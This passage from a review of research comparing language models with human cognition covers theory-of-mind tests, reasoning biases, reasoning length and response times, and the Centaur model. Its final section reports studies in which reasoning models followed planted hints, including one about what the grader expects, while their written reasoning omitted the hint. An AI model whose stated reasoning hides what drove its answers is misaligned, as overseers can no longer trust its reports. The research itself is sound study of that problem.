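In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested whether Ullman's results held more widely. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. The researchers wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's forty stories and gave them to several GPT models.

GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original Sally-Anne stories, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container instead of in it. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes.

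The older model could have done better on the altered stories without understanding transparency better. A model that always names the object's real location, as three-year-olds do, gets these stories right and the originals wrong. As models improved on the originals, they may have learned to name the first location by default, which is the wrong answer in the altered stories.

However, GPT-4 did not always name the first location. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character that the object had moved, and 68.8% when the question was about another character. A model that always named the first location would have scored zero on both. GPT-4's answers therefore depended on what characters had been told, though apparently not on what they could see.

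Shapira and colleagues suggest that the way people write may explain some of the failures. People seldom mention the obvious, and a story in which someone looks at a transparent bag and forms a correct belief is dull. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, even a useless label. Hu and colleagues add that psychologists usually act out these stories for children with dolls or puppets. A label on a toy bag is just part of the scene, but in a written story human readers also infer that the label matters, because somebody chose to mention it.

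The percentages are based on only 73 questions across the altered and original Sally-Anne stories combined. Each prompt also began with an example from another set of Sally-Anne stories, to show the model how to format its answer. This example may have led the model to treat the next story as another of the same kind.

### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks. He compared tasks that a model can't solve to white swans and tasks that it can solve to black swans. Finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones, or show how common each colour is.

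The complaint about the number of examples was fair, but Shapira and colleagues' larger set mostly answers it. The comparison with swans does not answer Ullman's main argument. Ullman accepts that the model solved the original tasks but disputes how it did so. A machine that had memorised its answers would also solve many of them.

Kosinski also argues that no experiment can prove that a model lacks theory of mind. Psychologists have had similar trouble with children, some of whom fail the standard false-belief task but show signs of the ability on simpler ones. But critics can argue that the original successes are weak evidence of theory of mind without proving that the model lacks it, and a failure on a closely matched story is relevant to that argument. Kosinski relied on the same reasoning when he revised the study and added true-belief controls.

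Unlike the argument about swans, Kosinski's suggestion that models may have trouble with transparency is a specific explanation that researchers can test.

### Finding the missing step

To conclude that Sam believes the transparent bag holds popcorn, a reader has to infer that she can see through the bag, that she looks at it, and that she recognises what is inside. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, stated these steps in the story one at a time. If stating a step raised a model's score, the model had probably been failing to infer it.

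The study used 14 of Shapira and colleagues' stories about mislabelled transparent containers and ran each version 20 times. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
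| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |

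Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against the simplest form of Kosinski's suggestion. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped a little. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

The last two rows are controls, because the added words might have helped just by lengthening the story, which put the label further from the question, or just by mentioning Anna's mind. Replacing "what is inside" with "what it says" kept the length almost the same, but GPT-4's score fell to 27%. With "visualises", which also refers to Anna's mind, it scored 56%. Both effects may have contributed, but neither explains a score of 90%.

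Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but lacks a robust theory of mind. The first claim is plausible, because the added sentence makes the story no more like the familiar version that GPT-4 could already solve. But the sentence also removes much of the inference the test requires. A reader told that Anna recognises the ice cream no longer has to work out what she knows from what she can see, which is part of what the test should measure.

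Keller and Eisenmann attribute the results more to models' limited knowledge of the world than to a limited ability to represent beliefs, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the missing step, from looking at something to recognising it, involves understanding both objects and minds. GPT-5.1's low score on *CogToM*'s see-know task suggests that newer models may still struggle with this step.

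### People fail altered tests too

Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues gave their altered stories to people, because they expected people to find the stories easy. Strachan and colleagues tested this in November 2023 with 757 adults, each of whom answered one altered story, with about fifty people per story. The GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

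This weakens the argument from fragility. The kind of ratio that measures what a perfect score is worth also applies to F, a failure on an altered story:

P(F | tracks beliefs) / P(F | uses a shortcut)

A model's failure on an altered story is weaker evidence of a shortcut when a model that tracks beliefs would be almost as likely to fail as one that uses a shortcut. Ullman assumed that a model that tracks beliefs would be very unlikely to fail. The best available estimate of that likelihood is how often people fail, since nobody doubts that adults can track beliefs. A model's failure therefore shows little on stories that many adults get wrong, but it is still informative on stories that nearly all adults get right.

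The estimate is rough because people may fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as skimming the story. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked the physical change. The size of the gap also matters, and Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse than people on these stories, though people were far from perfect.

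The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, as a claim about a difference in degree. Shapira and colleagues set a much stricter standard, writing that a model which fails at least one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that standard, many of the 757 adults wouldn't have it either.

### Stories chosen to defeat a model

Ullman did not publish a program for generating altered stories because he feared that developers would train models on its output. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a program, called ExploreToM. It builds stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone a fact. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows, and it uses this record to write questions and answers. Some stories include a character who watches in secret, or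 one who misses an event while looking at a phone.

ExploreToM searches for stories that a particular model finds hard. It adds a few actions at a time, tests the model on each partial story, and favours those on which the model scores lowest. On the stories it found, GPT-4o scored as low as 9% and Llama-3.1-70B as low as 0%.

Later papers often quote these two figures, but each is the model's lowest result across 18 types of story. GPT-4o's highest was 77%. The search selected every story for its difficulty, so even an average over all 18 types would not estimate how often GPT-4o fails on ordinary stories. GPT-4o got 61% right on a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories chosen to be difficult for it. The sample included more complex questions that the search had ignored. GPT-4o got 68% right on stories chosen to be difficult for Llama, so some of the difficulty was common to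 both models.

Sclar and colleagues checked 100 of the program's answers by hand and agreed with 99. This shows that the questions have clear answers, but it is not a fair comparison with people, because nobody had searched for the stories that people find hardest. Such a search would probably find some hard ones, given how adults did on Ullman's alterations.

The most useful ExploreToM result concerns questions that every character would answer the same way, such as where Anne is when everyone can see her. A model can answer these just by keeping track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' answers would differ. Llama and a third model, Mixtral, showed the same pattern. Much of the models' trouble was therefore with following the story, which reasoning about the characters' beliefs also requires. A low score on ExploreToM is good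 evidence that a model loses track of complicated events, but much weaker evidence that it has a particular difficulty reasoning about what people believe.

### Language statistics and false beliefs

Researchers can also change one feature of a story at a time and give every version to both people and models. Sean Trott and colleagues did this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using 41 open models and the 12 scenarios from EPITOME. They varied what the character saw, whether the last sentence used "thinks", and the order in which the story mentioned the two locations, which made 16 versions of each scenario. For an earlier study, 613 people had each completed one passage.

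For each passage, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

The result is positive if the model assigns a higher probability to the original location. A model sensitive to what the character knows should give a lower value when the character sees the move. After a correction for the number of models tested, 14 of the 41 did so reliably.

Sensitivity in this sense doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model might always give the original location a higher probability, but by a smaller margin when the character has seen the move. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right and models averaged 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. GPT-3 had also scored 74.5% in the earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

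Whether the character saw the move had a bigger effect on people's answers than on any model's. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect in people, so Trott and colleagues conclude that the language statistics these models learned do not yet explain it. This conclusion is limited to the models tested, because a larger model trained on the same kind of text might close the gap.

People and models were both more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This is not surprising, because English speakers often use "thinks" to hint that someone is wrong. The effect in people was within the range of the effects in models, so exposure to language could be enough to explain it. A researcher who changes the wording along with the events may therefore mistake the effect of one for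 the effect of the other.

### Results from 2026

The GPT and Llama models that failed these tests are no longer current. Ullman's stories, like Kosinski's, have long been online, so newer models may have trained on them, and their answers would provide little evidence. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, wrote that it is unsettled whether fragility distinguishes models from people, and examined the networks' internal workings instead.

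Another approach is to ask a model for more than the final answer. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob missed the move, so he should assume that Alice also believes the ball is in the box. *OmniToM* requires models to list every relevant belief of every character in each of 895 stories.

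The best model scored 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and extra ones. Scores dropped when models had to assign facts in the story to the characters who knew them. This fits the earlier evidence that models have trouble working out who knows what happened.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after its lists for 21 other stories had matched human ones best. A low score therefore partly measures disagreement with another language model about which beliefs are worth listing. Bawatneh and colleagues also do not compare the models with ordinary readers, who might leave out many beliefs they could easily work out if asked.

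### The same dispute about analogies

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems in their study. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

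Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 had relied on the familiar order of the alphabet. They wrote similar problems using alphabets with some letters swapped or with symbols in place of the letters, and included the new order in the prompt. People's scores stayed high, while those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required models to count positions in an unfamiliar list. The models of the time were bad at counting, which is a different ability from seeing an analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

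This is much the same argument as the one over transparent bags, but with better evidence on both sides. Lewis and Mitchell gave the altered problems to people, so they didn't have to assume that people could solve them. Webb and colleagues named a specific obstacle and showed that GPT-4 succeeded once they removed it. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule behind the analogy. It doesn't show that GPT-4 solved the problems as people did, since the people didn't need to run code. The model compared with people also had an extra tool, which makes it a different system from the one that had failed.

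### When a failure counts

Webb and colleagues defended GPT-4's competence by blaming its poor performance on the test conditions. Kosinski's remark about transparency was the same kind of defence. Such defences are sometimes right, but a determined defender could explain away any failure this way. To be convincing, the defender has to identify the extra demand in the test and show that the model succeeds without it.

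Even then, the help must not give away the answer. Shapira and colleagues warn that a prompt that leads a model through a problem may reveal the structure of the solution, much as the owner's hints did for Clever Hans. Letting GPT-4 count with code seems fair by this standard, since the code doesn't supply the analogy, but telling it that Anna recognises the ice cream is closer to a hint.

How much these extra demands matter depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues point out that a company planning to use a model where mistakes could hurt people may want it to handle every complication, whatever causes its failures. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can reason about beliefs should remove as many unrelated difficulties as possible and check the effect of those that remain.

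For a scientist comparing models with people, these studies suggest several requirements.

- People and models should get equivalent instructions, including any examples and any chance to work through the problem first. These choices affect scores. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got 79% on a set of questions about social situations when it simply chose an answer, and 72% when it had to reason in writing first.
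- People should answer the same items as the models. A score from an older study, or an assumption that people would get everything right, is a poor substitute.
- The material should be new to the model, and not only in its names and objects. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on almost 80,000 ExploreToM questions, and its score on an older set of Sally-Anne stories rose from 68% to 95%. On a test with much longer conversations it stayed below 1%. Hu and colleagues recommend open models, partly because companies can update closed ones with the very questions that researchers have sent them.
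- Researchers should run each item several times and in several wordings, because repeating an identical prompt would not have revealed the effect of Ullman's extra space.
- If researchers choose items because one model fails them, they should report how they chose them and test other models and people on the same items. They should also look for items that people get wrong and models get right.

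## Comparing errors and effort

A teacher who finds the same correct answers on two pupils' papers learns little about how the pupils worked, because every sound method leads to those answers. Shared mistakes reveal more. If two pupils miss the same ten questions, each with three equally tempting wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they choose the same wrong answer all ten times is about 1 in 59,000.

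A match like that must have a common cause, but not necessarily a shared method. One pupil may have copied from the other, or the questions may mislead pupils who use different methods. Both explanations also apply to language models. Their training text includes people's mistakes and textbooks that describe those mistakes, so a model may reproduce a human error without the process that leads people to make it.

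### Believable conclusions

Compare two arguments:

- All students read. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students read. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, may all be people who aren't students. People often accept the first argument but are much less likely to accept the second. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter affects a judgement that should depend only on logical form. In an experiment Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

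Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems because the classic ones are online, and they filled each logical form with believable statements ("ants are smaller than whales"), statements that reversed the facts, or nonsense words. In 2023 they gave 625 people one problem from each of three tasks: simple comparisons, syllogisms like those above, and a card puzzle. They later recruited another 360 people and offered them a bonus for solving the card puzzle.

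The comparisons were easy for both people and models, and content did not significantly affect accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did significantly better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. This was mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises.

Among syllogisms of the same type, those that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident, as measured by the gap between the probabilities of their top two answers, on problems that people took longer to answer. These results are better evidence of a similar process than the shared bias toward believable conclusions, because two systems could have that bias and still differ in which problems are hard for them.

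The card puzzle, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, gave a different result. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People usually choose D and 3, the two symbols in the rule. Both people and models tended to do better when the rule described something realistic, such as showing a passport before travelling abroad. But the models made fewer of the usual human mistakes, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. This suggests that the models used a different process, but the evidence isn't secure, because their mistakes sometimes looked more human when the researchers scored the answers differently.

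Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the content effects they found. Models may have copied faulty inferences from people's writing, or people and models may have acquired the same bias separately because it is useful to both. Most of what people hear and models read is believable, so favouring believable conclusions usually helps a person to be right and a model to predict the next word. Training a model without people's faulty arguments could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model still showed the effect, copying would be a less likely cause. But even if the bias has the same origin in people and models, it could work through different procedures in each.

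### Trick questions

If models learn people's mistakes from text, a better model may make more of them. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) found that this was true up to a point. The study tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 mathematical questions that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

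The researchers also recruited 500 people, who each answered a few of the questions. They excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help.

| | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they usually did not understand the question. Davinci-003 understood the questions well enough to be misled, and it gave the tempting answer more often than people did. This tendency largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

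Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but when Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88% and ChatGPT-3.5's didn't change significantly. Familiarity with the questions may explain more. Davinci-003's score on questions like the one about bats rose from 12% to 92% when the researchers gave it seven solved examples first. Subtracting one from the total time answers all of these questions, so a model can learn to get them right without learning anything about exponential growth. The researchers think ChatGPT's training probably included similar puzzles.

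This explanation works less well for a second set of 50 questions, which contained false assumptions. One asked who designed the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. Answering "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the mistake counted as an error if the model could say where the church is when asked separately. Davinci-003 made this kind of error on 72% of the questions. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88%, although the questions were too varied for one simple rule to work.

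According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 came from davinci-003 through further training for conversation. If so, that training reduced the share of tempting answers from 80% to 15%. A human-like pattern of errors can therefore be easy to remove, and finding it in one version of a model is weak evidence that the next version will show it. The absence of the pattern doesn't prove that a model's process is unlike a person's, since people who have seen such puzzles before may also avoid the tempting answers.

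*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* describes tests from December 2025 in which two later reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, answered questions about puzzling statements more accurately than people who could see the statement and the question together. However, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the published version of Lampinen and colleagues' study, found similar content effects in newer Gemini models. Asking a strong model to reason in writing made it fairly accurate even on abstract versions of the card puzzle.

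Some later models are still sensitive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as a preselected default. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more written reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive. GPT-5 became about as resistant as people, who are also sensitive to nudges, at low and medium levels of reasoning, which cost nearly 30 times and more than 100 times as much as the minimum level. The models' remaining weaknesses can therefore resemble people's even when the models score differently from people on trick questions.

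### Reasoning length and response time

Researchers can also use written reasoning to measure effort without relying on mistakes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. They counted tokens instead of measuring the models' speed, which depends on the hardware.

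The study used seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive reasoning. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that models wrote more on problems that took people longer. Among the categories, arithmetic required the least effort from both people and models, and ARC puzzles required the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task, between the length of models' reasoning and people's average response times. Squaring these figures shows that reasoning length accounted for 12% to 79% of the variation in those times.

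Question length could also explain the match, because longer questions take longer to read and may lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that required choosing between explanations. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, so the researchers removed its effect from both measures before comparing them. The remaining correlation was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, so reading time doesn't account for the whole match.

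Difficulty itself may account for much of the rest. A person with a pencil and a person with an abacus both take longer to add a longer column of numbers, even though they use different methods. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* therefore treats such correlations as evidence about how models allocate effort, not about their algorithms. De Varda and Fedorenko also leave open whether models use the same kinds of internal representation as people. De Varda told MIT News that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the computation probably happens in some other form.

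In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning contributed to its answers. They made the model write more, less or nothing at all before answering. This made little difference to its accuracy on five of the six tasks. They also compared one-digit and two-digit addition. People took longer on the two-digit problems, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. They suggest that the model learned to write more on hard problems because its training examples paired hard problems with long solutions.

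The experiment shows that the model didn't need the text to answer most of these problems, so the text's length is a poor measure of the computation they required. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model has no similarity to people, because a person can also answer an easy question correctly when rushed, and their normal response times may still reflect how they think. The comparison of additions is more direct, but it used only 12 problems.

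Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reached a different conclusion about arithmetic. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, and found that the number of tokens followed detailed patterns in what people find hard, including how difficulty varies with a problem's format. The larger model matched people better. The match on format is more informative than a general correlation with difficulty, because the amount of arithmetic alone can't explain why the same sum is harder in one format than in another. Training examples might still explain the match, if people write longer solutions for the formats they find harder.

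Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang also varied the models' reasoning effort across three settings, and the match with human response times hardly changed. They conclude that models acquire this match in training rather than by adjusting their effort to each problem. Vankov and colleagues also trace the match to training, so the teams disagree less about its origin than about what it implies about reasoning.

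A model's reasoning text can also be longer because of wasted effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek-R1 often kept checking its work after reaching the right answer. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, add that some of the text may reflect a required format or style. They call the assumption that the number of tokens corresponds to human response times a linking hypothesis, which is a claim about which model output to compare with which human measurement. Researchers have to defend that hypothesis separately, because the apparent match between model and human may weaken or disappear under a different one. The text also may not be a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

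### A model fitted to human choices

Researchers can also train a model to match people directly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, wrote out each person's session as text, and trained the model, which they named Centaur, to predict the choices.

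They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the choice a person actually made on occasion i, its score over N choices is

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the choice a person made of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

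Centaur also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data. It did better than Llama when the researchers changed a familiar task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task. On logical reasoning, which the researchers left out of the training data altogether, Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

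Marcel Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own in a few experiments, so that it responded to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one, players choose a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and look for treasure there. Some players repeat a choice that led to treasure, while others also consider whether the ship went to its usual planet. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture of strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* counts this mixture as the human error profile for the task because the first strategy is worse.

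As with the two pupils, this match is weak evidence of a shared process. Centaur was trained to reproduce people's choices, including the bad ones, so it would probably make human-like mistakes whatever procedure it used. Its success on new tasks is better evidence that it learned something general. But people choose in similar ways across similar experiments, and a model could learn those patterns without using the procedure that produces them.

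### Objections to Centaur

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely enough, that it lacks basic human limitations, and that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Vankov and colleagues, including Bowers, cite a memory test in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. Most people can manage about seven, so Centaur does not remember digits the way people do.

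*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well, but that its own behaviour diverged systematically from theirs. A model given someone's earlier choices can predict the next one partly from that person's habits, but it has no human choices to continue when it acts alone.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depended on knowing what the task was. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, and changed the text in three ways:

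- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur mostly ignored the order and again beat the psychologists' models on all four.
- They removed everything except the person's sequence of choices. Centaur still did better on two of the four.

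Wei Liu and Nai Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. The third test supports this conclusion best, because Centaur had no information about the task. The second is less convincing because the text still showed a person who had often pressed other keys, and a good predictor would expect that person to keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so its predictions did depend on the missing information.

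The objection about explanation would remain even if Centaur passed every behavioural test. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. Shah and colleagues point out that a good average fit can hide failures on the comparisons an experiment was designed to test.

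Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products on the basis of four experts' ratings. DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted people's choices better than earlier theories, but much less well than Centaur. To find what the rule had missed, the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The formula is the explanation, and other psychologists can test it.

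### Models compared with people across many experiments

A model that researchers haven't fitted to an experiment is a better test of whether human-like answers arise without direct imitation. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as how much someone deserves blame for an accident, had no correct answer. The researchers therefore compared the models' answers with people's, using R², the squared correlation between the average human and average model answers.

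| Material | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures compare the averages of two groups, so they show how well a model of people in general could do. Group averages are steadier than one person's answers, so the human figure of 0.93 doesn't mean that a typical person would score that high. The human figures also come from the 179 experiments with enough data on individuals, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same material. A more direct comparison used 15 experiments and 521 new participants. Their average answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original human data, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

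Jinzhou Wu and colleagues considered whether models differ from people because the models reason better. On the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also tended to resemble people more on experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. These results count against that explanation, though they come from only 11 experiments.

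Larger models matched people better. Among models with public weights, newer ones did not match people better on text or images once the researchers controlled for size. Agreement varied greatly within a single topic, and sometimes between experiments in the same paper, so a general statement that models do or don't judge as people do would hide most of the variation. CogGym doesn't include response times, so it can't show whether models and people find the same questions difficult.

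Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to distinguish imitating a person's work from understanding how that person thinks. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and divided each researcher's work by topic. They then gave a model a researcher's papers on earlier topics and asked it to reason about a problem from the most recent topic as that researcher would. A model that had only picked up favourite methods or phrases should gain little from the earlier papers, because the topic had changed.

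GPT-5-nano, another language model, rated the results from 1 to 5 on several measures. One was whether the reasoning started from the researcher's usual assumptions and way of framing problems:

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| The researcher's papers on the same topic | 3.55 | 4.07 |
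| The researcher's actual reasoning on the problem | 3.77 | 4.29 |

The researcher's earlier papers helped the models more than someone else's papers did, but no more than having no papers. Papers on the same topic helped much more, as one would expect if the models mostly borrowed topic-specific ideas. On two other measures, which concerned the researcher's preferred strategies and the approaches they avoided, earlier papers helped slightly more than none, so the models may have learned a little that carried over across topics.

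The test's measure of thinking has a weakness. Yuxuan Gu and colleagues took each researcher's reasoning from the introductions to published papers, which authors write after they have solved the problem and revise with colleagues and reviewers in mind. Authors use an introduction to make a case for their work, and may leave out the false starts and guesses that led to it. A model could match the introduction perfectly and still reason quite differently from how the researcher did while solving the problem.

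## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence of process

Researchers can also ask for an explanation. A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers, and it will readily explain an answer afterwards, as people do. If these accounts were reliable, researchers could use them to settle questions that choices and errors leave open.

However, an agent's account of its choices is also an output. Suppose the agent that always holds fire also reports that it wants peace. An agent with no preferences could do the same by following one rule for holding fire and another for producing the report. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers the report, because it counts as one more action in the policy π. The report is evidence of what the agent wants only if whatever produced the choice also helped to produce the report, and researchers have to test whether it did.

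### What makes an account faithful

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies everything causally important to the model's answer and correctly describes how those factors combine. A faithful explanation can still leave out most of what happens inside the network.

In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and that the total is 30 cm. A faithful account has to meet four requirements:

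- Each step matters. If someone could replace "the third side is 13 cm" with its opposite and the model would still answer 30, the step is irrelevant.
- The answer depends on the steps. Suppose the prompt also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. The steps are then not the real reason for its answer.
- The account is complete, so it mentions every critical cause.
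- The steps are sound by the relevant standard, such as logic or law.

The last requirement can conflict with the others, because a truthful account of a bad inference would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may itself reason incorrectly and don't apply the requirement strictly.

### Adding a hint

Most tests of faithfulness check whether a model's written reasoning is complete. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused those switches, so a complete account would mention it.

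Miles Turpin and colleagues reported the best-known early result in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

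Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models probably did not omit it for lack of space. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same training in reasoning.

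Richard Young then ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The five hints that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches to the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

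| What the hint said | Share of switches with the hint acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Share by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
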